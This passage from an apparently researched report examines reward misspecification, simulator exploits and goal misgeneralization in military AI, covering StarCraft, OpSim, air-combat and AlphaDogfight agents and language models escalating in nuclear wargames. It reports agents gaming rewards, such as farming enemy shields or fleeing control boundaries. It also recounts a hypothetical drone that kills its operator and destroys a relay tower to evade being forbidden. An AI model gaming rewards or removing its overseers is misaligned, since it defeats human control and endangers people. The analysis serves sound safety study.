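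"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) tested nine faulty rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing Riverraid, an aircraft video game. The researchers made agents more capable mainly by enlarging their networks, and in some tests by training them longer or giving them finer control or better information. With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents scored higher on the faulty reward but did worse at the real task.

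With four of the rewards, the change was abrupt. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars onto the motorway, slightly slowing the traffic already there. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed because the motorway traffic no longer had to slow down, but the stopped cars never finished their journeys. Tests of the smaller agents would not have revealed this behaviour.

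Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector they reported in detail scored below 60% on at least one task. Some Riverraid agents exploited a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of a level, where it could survive without shooting.

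These agents changed because the new behaviour earned more reward. When the reward is correct, an agent pursuing a proxy goal never earns more than the best agent pursuing the intended goal, so there is less reason to expect the same sudden change as agents improve. But the experiment shows that developers cannot assume a larger policy will behave like a smaller one they have already tested.

### Whether these agents have goals

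Some researchers object that "goal" is a loose name for correlations a network has learned. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that the same behaviour fits many goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger. Similarly, an agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level might be trying to move right or to reach the wall.

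*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a test that separates goals from habits. Researchers move the water in a maze and see whether a rat soon stops going to the old place. If it does, they take this as evidence of a goal, because the rat has combined what it wants with new knowledge. CoinRun agents kept running to the coin's old place, which looks more like habit, although they had no further training that would have let them adjust. The agent that followed a misleading guide is a clearer case of habit, because it kept following while its own inputs included negative rewards.

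Defenders of the term can accept much of this. Langosco and colleagues' definition draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) explains that, on this view, there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only how well that description fits. Describing a system by its goal is then useful if it predicts what the system will do.

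Experiments can rule out some descriptions of an agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through the wall at the end of CoinRun levels. The agents kept going in all 114 cases, so "moving right" described their goal better than "reaching the wall". But the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. Someone using those estimates to identify the agents' goal would have wrongly concluded that it was to reach the wall.

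Brown and Young's results are the strongest evidence against the objection, because an arbitrary label would not predict nearly nine in ten held-out choices. But they also partly support it. The method closely resembles a standard model of Pavlovian conditioning and predicts choices using little more than learned values for colours and shapes, so the agents may have nothing inside them that resembles a human goal. This makes little difference for a weapon, because a policy that reliably steers towards strong signals will attack the airport's radar whether its preference is a goal or a habit.

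Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Mini and colleagues found "cheese channels" in a maze agent's network and could redirect the agent by altering them, so at least part of that network tracked the target. A forum post, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, builds on this work.

More seriously for weapons, a description of an agent's goal can fit every test and still fail in new conditions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites proofs that distribution shift strictly limits what observers can infer about goals from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues' formal test for goal misgeneralization correctly classified example paths in a small grid, but they expect the calculation to become intractable in large environments and say the test does not naturally fit systems of several agents. These limits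 would make it hard to apply to a drone swarm.

### From mazes to weapons

Preferences can survive retraining, and this is the finding most relevant to military systems because developers may well retrain an existing policy for a new threat instead of starting again. Suppose engineers first train the radar drone against ships and then retrain it against air-defence radars on land, in scenes without any ships. Its preference for ships' radars would not reduce its reward in the second stage, so the preference might survive. Near a coast, the drone could then attack a ferry. Training might remove the preference if the second stage included ships and gave no reward for attacking them. Anyone assessing such a drone would need to know its whole training history, since Brown and Young's predictions were worse when they used only the last stage.

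The results on salient features apply less directly to military systems. They are a reason to worry about any cue that is easy to learn and nearly always accompanies the right target, as signal strength does for the radar drone, but they do not show which cues a military policy would follow. The preference for shapes over colours reflects how particular networks process images, whereas the drone's policy receives a list of emitters with their types, directions and signal strengths.

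The mazes were also tiny compared with a battlefield. A larger network trained on more varied scenes might learn fewer proxy goals, or ones harder to notice. None of these experiments estimates how often a proxy goal would survive in a real system whose developers were trying to prevent it.

Finally, these maze experiments included no adversary trying to mislead the agents, as an enemy using decoys would. Failure rates measured with randomly placed objects could therefore be far lower than those in war.

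## Reinforcement-learned agents in combat simulations and wargames

Unlike the mazes, combat simulations have an opponent, many units and rewards that resemble military objectives. Researchers have reported several cases in which agents trained in these simulations behaved in ways their designers did not want. In most of these cases, the unwanted behaviour already earned reward during training, so it was not goal misgeneralization.

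### StarCraft teams that found easier ways to score

The two best-described cases come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in StarCraft II in which a separate learning agent controls each unit on a team. In one, the agents let enemy shields recover so that they could shoot them down again. For example, if an enemy unit has 100 hit points and 100 shield points, and each point removed earns a reward of 1, destroying the unit at once earns 200. A team that instead strips the shield repeatedly, letting it recover each time, earns 100 per cycle, so it is ahead by the third cycle and can continue until the battle ends.

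This is reward misspecification rather than a simulator exploit, because shields regenerate under the game's rules and a more accurate simulator would not have helped. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, described the behaviour for Dharna and colleagues but did not say how the team noticed it.

In the other case, the researchers trained agents without reward shaping, the practice of giving extra rewards for intermediate steps such as causing damage. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the experiments, recalls that rewards were rising and the team thought its agents were learning to win. When the researchers looked at the battles, they saw units running out of the "field of control", the area in which the learning agents commanded them. Outside it, StarCraft's built-in AI took over and fought competently. The researchers then changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no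 longer take over.

This was a simulator exploit. The reward correctly favoured winning, but the simulator allowed a way to win that no real force has, since a real tank platoon does not get a better commander by leaving its sector. Dharna and colleagues note that they would have classified the case as reward hacking if the researchers had penalized the agents for leaving instead of changing the boundary. A classification that depends on the fix is not very useful. A better test is whether the same reward would have produced the intended behaviour in a faithful simulator. It probably would have in the boundary case, but not in the shield case.

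### Tanks on impassable ground

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory had a similar problem in a more military setting. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, they trained AI commanders for a scenario called TigerClaw, in which a brigade attacks across a wadi, or desert valley, with few crossing points. They built the scenario in StarCraft II and then in OpSim, a simulator military staffs use for planning.

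| Event | Reward in StarCraft II | Reward in OpSim |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy unit destroyed | +10 | +1 |
| Own unit destroyed | −10 | −1 |
| Enemy unit damaged | none | +0.5 |
| Own unit damaged | none | −0.5 |
| Movement | +10 for crossing the wadi, −10 for retreating | −0.01 per kilometre from the destination, at every step |

In early experiments, the agent exploited a simulator flaw that let armoured units cross terrain meant to be impassable. In a scenario built around scarce crossing points, this could remove much of the difficulty. The researchers warn that people often miss such exploits during training and discover them only when they carefully examine the trained policy's behaviour. They also point out that reinforcement learning can help find faults in simulators. This works only if somebody examines the battles as well as the scores.

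The researchers also worried that trained commanders would sacrifice units whenever this raised the final reward. Under the StarCraft reward, losing one unit to destroy two yields a net reward of 10. The OpSim reward also penalizes delay. A unit 10 kilometres from its destination reduces the reward by 0.1 per step, so ten steps at that distance reduce it as much as losing the unit. A human commander might reject either trade. The researchers tried to discourage sacrifice by penalizing losses, but found the penalty hard to balance against the other objectives.

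A reward is misspecified if it values soldiers' lives differently than the commander it is supposed to serve does. The study raises this as a general concern and does not describe a battle in which it happened. In the OpSim results, the trained commander instead lost fewer of its own units than a commander that followed rules written by military experts. Its average losses fell from about 4 units to 0.4, while the enemy's rose from 5.4 to 8.4. It did this by fighting only with its most lethal units and keeping the vulnerable ones out of contact.

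### Wargame agents that failed on larger boards

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California studied what can happen when agents leave the conditions they trained in, using Atlatl, a simple turn-based wargame played on a hexagonal grid. The game's score counts enemy units destroyed, friendly units lost and control of urban areas.

*Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) describes an agent that chooses among several behaviour models, some scripted and some learned. Before each action, neural networks predict the final score each model would achieve, and the agent uses the model with the highest predicted score. The agent performed 62.6% better than the best single model.

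Scotty Black's dissertation, *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, then combined such agents in a hierarchy meant to handle larger battles. A "Commander" chooses a 10-by-10-space area, a "Manager" chooses a 5-by-5-space area within it, and an "Operator" moves a single unit or attacks with it. Black trained the learned models one level at a time, starting with the Operators, and designed rewards for each level. The final test was 10,000 random games on 20-by-20-space boards, with 9 to 27 units on each side.

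| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Simple scripted agent, no hierarchy | 94 |
| Three scripted levels that concentrate on cities | −9 |
| Full hierarchy, choosing among scripted and learned models | −949 |
| One learned model at each of the three levels | −1,670 |
| Scripted Commander and Manager, learned Operator | −1,699 |

The learned Operator in the last row had been the best of eleven Operators on the small boards it trained on, where it averaged 144, compared with 113 for the simple scripted agent. On the large boards, it was part of the worst combination Black tested. The dissertation suggests that the learned models may not have generalized from their training scenes. It also mentions possible conflicts between levels and notes that Black tuned each component separately but not the whole system.

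Capability failure is the most likely explanation, but average scores cannot rule out a wrong goal. An Operator that skilfully hunted enemy units and ignored the cities would also score badly. The Commander models give some reason to consider this possibility, since all seven had negative average scores when Black tested them separately, yet replays showed them making sensible choices. A researcher could test what an agent was pursuing by placing a city and a weak enemy unit in opposite directions and recording which it approached, much as Brown and Young did with coloured shapes. The dissertation reports no test of this kind.

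### Rewards in simulated air combat

In air combat, small changes to a reward have produced clearly different behaviour. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained separate policies for fighting and escaping in a two-dimensional simulator. The escape policy's reward consisted only of penalties: 2 for being destroyed, 2 for destroying a friendly aircraft and 5 for leaving the combat area.

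They compared this reward with two that seemed more helpful. One added a bonus of 0.1 for every step the aircraft spent more than 13 kilometres from its opponents and subtracted 0.1 when it was within 6 kilometres. The other also required the aircraft to fly faster than 600 knots to earn the bonus. Agents trained with either version survived for less time than those trained on penalties alone. Defeats increased most with the speed bonus, and the researchers saw aircraft leaving the area more often in those battles.

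Selmonaj and colleagues explain that agents could collect enough bonuses to finish with a positive total even after being destroyed. Twenty steps of bonus cancel the penalty for destruction and fifty cancel the penalty for leaving, while an episode lasts up to 300 steps. This cannot be the whole explanation, because an aircraft earns no more bonuses once it is out of the battle and so still has a reason to stay in. Discounting may have contributed. With their discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 5 that lies 50 steps ahead counts for only about 0.38 in the agent's present decision, roughly the value of four steps of bonus. An agent could therefore favor flying fast towards the edge until it was too late to turn. This is reward misspecification, because the designers wanted aircraft to survive inside the area and the added bonuses worked against that.

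The same study shows how a reward can reflect a judgement that an air force might not share. The fighting policy's reward already penalized an agent for shooting down a friendly aircraft. When the researchers also penalized the agent that was shot down, friendly kills fell but draws increased. They kept the original reward, reasoning that accepting some risk of friendly fire improved combat performance. The agents did nothing wrong by that standard, but a commander with pilots in the friendly aircraft might well have preferred the draws.

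Researchers also disagree about whether to reward individuals or teams. Selmonaj and colleagues added half of the teammates' rewards to each agent's own, which produced the worst results of the three fighting rewards they tested. The more agile type of aircraft earned more in training, while the other type earned less. They suspect that sharing made it hard to tell which agent had earned the reward, so some agents could become lazy.

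Dantas and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in work on combat beyond visual range for Dantas's doctoral thesis, completed in June 2025. They simulated two-against-two engagements between F-16s. In early tests, they rewarded each agent for its own success, such as getting closer to an opponent. The agents then pursued conflicting aims and left their formation uncovered. The researchers switched to a reward calculated for the whole team, which is high when the friendly aircraft point at the enemy while the enemy points away. Brazilian Air Force pilots who watched recordings of the resulting battles recognized mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training.

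The early failure was again reward misspecification. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were qualitative and not controlled, so they are weaker evidence than the results of Selmonaj and colleagues. The two findings may also be compatible. Dantas and colleagues based their reward on the position of a whole formation of identical aircraft, whereas Selmonaj and colleagues shared rewards for individual combat results between two unequal types of aircraft. Neither study shows which kind of reward is better in general.

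The team reward is a proxy for winning, because it does not reward hitting the enemy. Agents could in principle hold a good position for as long as possible and never finish the fight, like the StarCraft teams that waited for shields to recover. The evidence suggests that they did not, since the best-performing algorithm produced short battles as well as high rewards. Dantas and colleagues interpret this as a sign of decisive engagements, and they plan to add a term for the probability of a kill to the reward.

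### AlphaDogfight and the head-on attack

The best-known example of surprising behaviour by a learned military agent comes from DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020. Eight teams entered software that flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one gun fights. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes the final event from the Lockheed Martin team's point of view. The entries fought the organizers' agents on the first day and one another on the second, and the best four met in a knockout tournament on the third.

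Host (2020) reported in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* that an agent from Heron Systems, a small defence contractor, won the tournament and then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 on 20 August. Heron had trained the agent by reinforcement learning over 4 billion simulated dogfights, according to *AI Versus Ace*. Lockheed Martin's agent finished second and won its own match 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

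The contest was much simpler than real combat. Each agent received its opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining health without sensor noise, and could adjust its controls 50 times a second. DARPA officials said during the broadcast that it would be a long time before pilots were ready to hand over control to such a system in combat (Breaking Defense, 2020).

An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance d between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was:

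D = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

The formula gave a value of 0 at 3,000 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. It rewarded getting close but ignored the direction of attack.

According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, Heron's agent turned straight towards its opponent at the start of each fight, flew at it while firing and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force and Navy pilots in training are not normally allowed to fly directly at each other or come within 500 feet. Anyone watching could see that the agent was flying this way.

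Pope and colleagues explain how the same tactic arose in their agent, which switched between three learned policies. They rewarded one policy for getting behind the opponent and penalized it for following too closely. They rewarded the other two for pointing at the opponent, whichever way the opponent was facing, and both learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. The team understood the cause and kept both policies because they helped the agent win.

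Nothing in this suggests goal misgeneralization. The agents were scored in the contest much as in training, and they won. The head-on attack was a success if the goal was to win simulated gun fights. If DARPA wanted agents that fought within the limits set for human pilots, the reward was misspecified because it lacked a rule to enforce them. Even then, the right rule depends on the intended use. The 500-foot limit protects aircrew in peacetime training, and a force might accept more risk of collision for an inexpensive, uncrewed aircraft.

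Adding a missing rule takes some care. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) gives a simulated combat drone its final reward only if it destroys the opponent with a missile, not by ramming. But it doesn't penalize ramming, and another part of the reward still increases as the two aircraft get closer, until they collide. A safer design keeps the rule against collisions outside the learned policy. Dantas and colleagues let their policy control only the engagement, while hand-written rules still handled collision avoidance and reactions to threats.

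Heron's success may also have depended on the simulator. In The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), a DARPA official with the call sign "Animal" suggested that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact". Nobody has shown that it was, but Pope and colleagues found that their own policies were sensitive to details with no counterpart in an aircraft. The same network's outputs differed by about a millionth on different graphics processors, and over thousands of control adjustments these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places. Perfect information probably also helped the head-on attack, because a fast pass leaves only a moment to aim and a real sensor would measure the opponent's position less exactly.

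### The "rogue drone" and other invented cases

A more alarming but hypothetical scenario has influenced public debate far more than any of these experiments. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites. When a human operator forbade a strike, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalized this, it destroyed the communications tower that relayed the operator's orders. Many news outlets reported the story as a real test. Hamilton then explained that it was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation, which the Air Force also said.

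The story is therefore not evidence about how trained systems behave. Even as a hypothetical, it describes reward misspecification. The imagined drone got more reward by removing its operator, and then the tower, because the reward function did not make obedience worthwhile.

In a less dramatic version involving goal misgeneralization, the drone would earn 1 for each authorized strike and 0 for each forbidden one, but operators in training would forbid only one strike in 1,000. A drone that ignored the operator would average 0.999 per strike, just as the radar drone did when it followed the strongest signal. If a force then used it near a city, where operators often had to forbid strikes, it would carry out the forbidden strikes without needing to attack the operator.

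Colijn and Podar also use invented scenarios to illustrate the risks of autonomous weapons, including their surveillance drone that tracks aid convoys. In another, a system tasked with reducing enemy presence by minimizing the sound of gunfire begins to attack construction sites and fireworks. That would be reward misspecification, since quiet is a poor measure of enemy presence. In a third, a defensive unit ignores an order to withdraw because it conflicts with its objective to defend "at all costs". Such scenarios can help reviewers think of situations to test, but they don't show how likely a failure is, and most leave out the training conditions and reward needed to classify it.

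### No confirmed case, but few suitable tests

None of the eight cases from actual simulations is a confirmed example of goal misgeneralization. Five are cases of reward misspecification, although two of these, the sacrifice of units and the head-on attacks, are failures only if the designers wanted something the reward left out. Two are simulator exploits, and the poor performance of the Atlatl hierarchy is probably a capability failure.

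Reward misspecification and simulator exploits are almost certainly more common than this short list suggests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue". In one of its examples, a drone rewarded for providing coverage hovers near users while its battery runs dangerously low. Developers who find such a problem usually correct the reward or the simulator and have little reason to write a paper about it. Dharna and colleagues observe that researchers mostly share such stories informally. Of the 26 in their collection, 16 had not been documented before, and the StarCraft researchers sent in their accounts seven years after the benchmark appeared. The Army study mentions its tanks on impassable ground in a single sentence. Military secrecy probably hides other cases.

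Goal misgeneralization is absent from the published cases for a different reason, which is that hardly anyone has run a test that could reveal it. The Army researchers trained their StarCraft commander on the TigerClaw scenario and tested it in 100 more battles on the same scenario. Dantas and colleagues used opponents that followed fixed rules, and they acknowledge that their policy may have become too specialized against a predictable enemy. Selmonaj and colleagues tested agents trained in two-against-two fights in battles of up to five against five, and the agents won about as often as before. But adding aircraft does not separate the goal of destroying the enemy from any obvious proxy for it, so this result shows only that the agents' skills carried over. Published cases are also biased towards failures that people can see during training, when a proxy goal rarely shows.

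In TigerClaw, the attacking force always had to cross the wadi in the same direction, much as the agents in CoinRun always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers could easily have tested for goal misgeneralization by starting the force on the opposite bank, with the enemy and the objectives on the other side. A commander that had learned to seek out the enemy would have attacked in the new direction, while one that had learned to move towards a particular edge of the map might still have manoeuvred its units skilfully, but away from the battle.

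## Language models in crisis wargames

Developers first train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict the next word in a huge collection of texts, which is not reinforcement learning. Most developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer. They may also reward it for solving problems with checkable answers, such as the mathematics problems in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Few of these tasks resemble war, so a model that plays a national leader in a simulated crisis is far outside the conditions in which it was rewarded, and it could be pursuing a proxy goal.

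Several groups have run crisis wargames with language models since 2024. The models often escalated, sometimes as far as nuclear strikes, but the escalation is goal misgeneralization only if it happened for a particular reason.

### Three explanations of escalation

A model in a wargame may be pursuing a goal it learned in training. For example, developers may want a model to help people without causing serious harm, but train it almost entirely on harmless tasks. Pursuing the goal "achieve whatever objective the user sets" would then earn almost the same reward as pursuing the intended goal. The two goals could lead to different actions in a crisis that a nuclear strike would win.

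Models may also escalate because they imitate the texts they learned from. If those texts focus on crises that got worse, a model may continue a simulated crisis in the same way, regardless of what behaviour later training rewarded.

The game itself may instead explain the escalation. Escalating is a good strategy if the rules favour the more forceful side or the prompt (the model's written instructions) requires victory.

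All three could be partly true, but they predict different results when researchers change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What to compare | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal carried over from training | The same model before and after reinforcement learning | More escalation afterwards, even with a neutral prompt |
| Imitation of texts | The same game in different languages or with different historical cues | Escalation varies with the texts the game calls to mind |
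| Rules or prompt | The same model with neutral instructions and no advantage for force | Much less escalation |

### Eight nations run by one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a language model each run a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Each day, the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

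They scored each nation's actions by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. A nation that opened peace talks and launched one nuclear strike on the same day would score 58. These are the results for the neutral scenario, which began without any attack:

| Model | Average escalation score | Nuclear strikes as a share of actions |
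|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 0.21% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.44 | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.10 | 7.08% |

GPT-4-Base had not gone through RLHF, so comparing it with GPT-4 is a rough test of RLHF's effect. GPT-4-Base escalated more, which is evidence against the escalation coming from a goal carried over from RLHF. But GPT-4-Base also follows instructions poorly, so its nuclear strikes may reflect near-random choice more than a tendency to escalate. An agent picking at random from the 27 actions would choose one of the two nuclear strikes 7.4% of the time.

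Rivera and colleagues also tried seven changes to the prompt on three of the models. None significantly changed a model's average score, although ten runs could easily miss a moderate effect. Removing the nations' goals reduced GPT-3.5's share of violent and nuclear actions. Those goals were often provocative. For example, one nation wanted to regain its historic borders "by all available means". The researchers suggest that the models may escalate because they imitate scholars of international relations, who write more about escalation than de-escalation, but they did not test this.

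Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model that they describe as lacking RLHF. The model still escalated, so RLHF is not necessary for escalation. When they lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, from 1 to 0.01, the average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 3.33. If the model had been consistently pursuing conflict, making its choices less random should not have lowered the score, so some of the escalation probably came from unlikely choices that the model made more often at the higher temperature.

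Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the score to 2.76 and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result shows that a user who wants restraint can get more of it, at least from this model, but it provides little evidence about how the model behaves when a user forgets to ask for restraint or asks for victory.

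### Models and human experts in the same game

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national-security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The experts played in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played separately, with 80 simulated games for each configuration. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

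The models were less aggressive than the experts in some ways and more aggressive in others. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were all more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive, and closer to the experts, when they wrote out a discussion among the players before answering.

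GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's three priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model. The models were therefore responding to objectives but not imitating the particular people described, although they could still have been reproducing what texts generally say about such crises. Lamparth and colleagues had told the models to simulate human players accurately, so the experiment mainly measures how well they did that, not what they would pursue as decision-makers.

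### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to strategic nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

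| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic nuclear threat | Games with strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The tactical column covers every action at or above a certain level, so it may include games in which a model threatened a strategic strike without using any weapon. GPT-5.2 never chose strategic nuclear war, but it twice chose a lesser step that the simulator's random accidents then raised to the maximum. The post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne's totals include these accidents, although Payne's text explains them.

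The wargame's rules favoured nuclear strikes, so the preference suggested by the headline of Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) is not the only possible explanation for them. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. On the game's scale, all-out conventional war counted as 100 and a strategic nuclear threat as 850, but the threat counted as only 350 until one side used a nuclear weapon. Against an opponent at 100, the first nuclear use therefore widened the gap from 250 to 750, so a limited strike could triple the value of later threats. The models received the result of each turn but not these numbers.

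No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming". The same rules help explain this result, because a concession gave up ground to any opponent who did not concede as much. Some prompts also encouraged the use of force, including one that contained the line "success requires decisive nuclear action".

Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under identical conditions, so the framing cannot have determined their choices. The differences between models must come from how developers built and trained them, but the framing could still have caused the high level of escalation they had in common.

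GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between types of game. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of eight with deadlines. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the only cause. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, with four models and 320 games. War broke out in 65% of ordinary games, but in every game when the models were told that play would last exactly ten periods. For Anthropic's Sonnet model, the rate rose from 0% to 100%. Letting the players communicate made war less common. A known end point removes the future benefits of cooperation, so this pattern fits the rules explanation well.

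Payne suggests that RLHF taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, and that this preference persisted in open-ended games even as it kept the model from winning. This is the most specific proposal in these studies of a goal carried over from training, and the developers probably intended that restraint. Payne could not confirm this explanation without access to OpenAI's training methods.

### The same models in different games

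Two studies from August 2026 changed the prompts more systematically. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate, and its prompt said the leadership expected it to win. In one scenario, the country was certain to win without a strike, but GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still launched in all 30 English runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones.

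Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The rules and payoffs were the same, so they cannot explain the difference. Touchent proposes that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, which would support imitation as the explanation. But safety training may also work differently across languages. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, and the instruction to reason in English had itself raised Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%.

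In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. The scenarios had no opponent to beat and no correct answer. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

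GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results:

| Study | Setting | GPT-5.2's nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Open-ended contest | Crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games |
| Payne | Contest with a deadline | Crossed it in 100% of games |
| Touchent | One decision, told to win, no retaliation possible | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
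| Jensen and colleagues | Recommendation with no contest | Under 2% of answers |

The measures differ, since a long game gives a model more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question does. Even so, a gap this large is strong evidence that the game's design largely determines how often a model uses them.

Jensen and colleagues also measured the effect of wording directly. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear threats and use by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points for three of the eight models. Changing the country had a larger effect. Averaged across models, the rate was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. The models seem to be partly imitating what they have read about each country. In a sample of answers about China, for example, a quarter cited its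 policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The differences may also reflect sound advice, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% the model mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) had found similar inconsistency in five older models' written recommendations. A model with a strong goal of escalating or avoiding escalation should answer more consistently.

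### The missing comparison

Across these studies, models escalate readily in some games, and how much they escalate depends heavily on the rules, the prompt and the model. It remains unclear whether any of this escalation comes from a goal learned through reinforcement learning. Only Rivera and colleagues compared training stages, but their base model could hardly follow the game. Jensen and colleagues used neutral scenarios, but they tested only finished models whose training they could not examine.

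A better experiment would compare copies of one model saved before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that reward winning, such as coding contests. Both copies would need enough training to follow instructions. Researchers would then give them simulated crises in which a restrained option met the stated objective as well as a violent one, without telling them to win. If only the later copy chose violence, and did so consistently, that would be good evidence that it had carried over a goal from the reinforcement learning.

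Even then, researchers would have to establish what the developers intended. When a user asks a model to win a fictional game, launching a fictional missile may be what the developers want. A drive to win becomes a proxy goal only when the intended goal requires different behavior, as it would if a real staff officer asked for options to end a crisis.

### Games without real stakes

Critics object that behaviour in a game is weak evidence of behaviour in a war. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks reply to Payne, calls it a "category error" to treat games played entirely by models as wargaming, because wargaming is a way of studying how people think. It accepts that such games can help researchers understand the models.

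Rivera and colleagues' prompts offer a small test of whether models are more careful when told that the stakes are real. In the standard prompt, the researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences. When they instead told the models that it was purely a simulation, average escalation did not change significantly, and GPT-3.5 may have become less violent.

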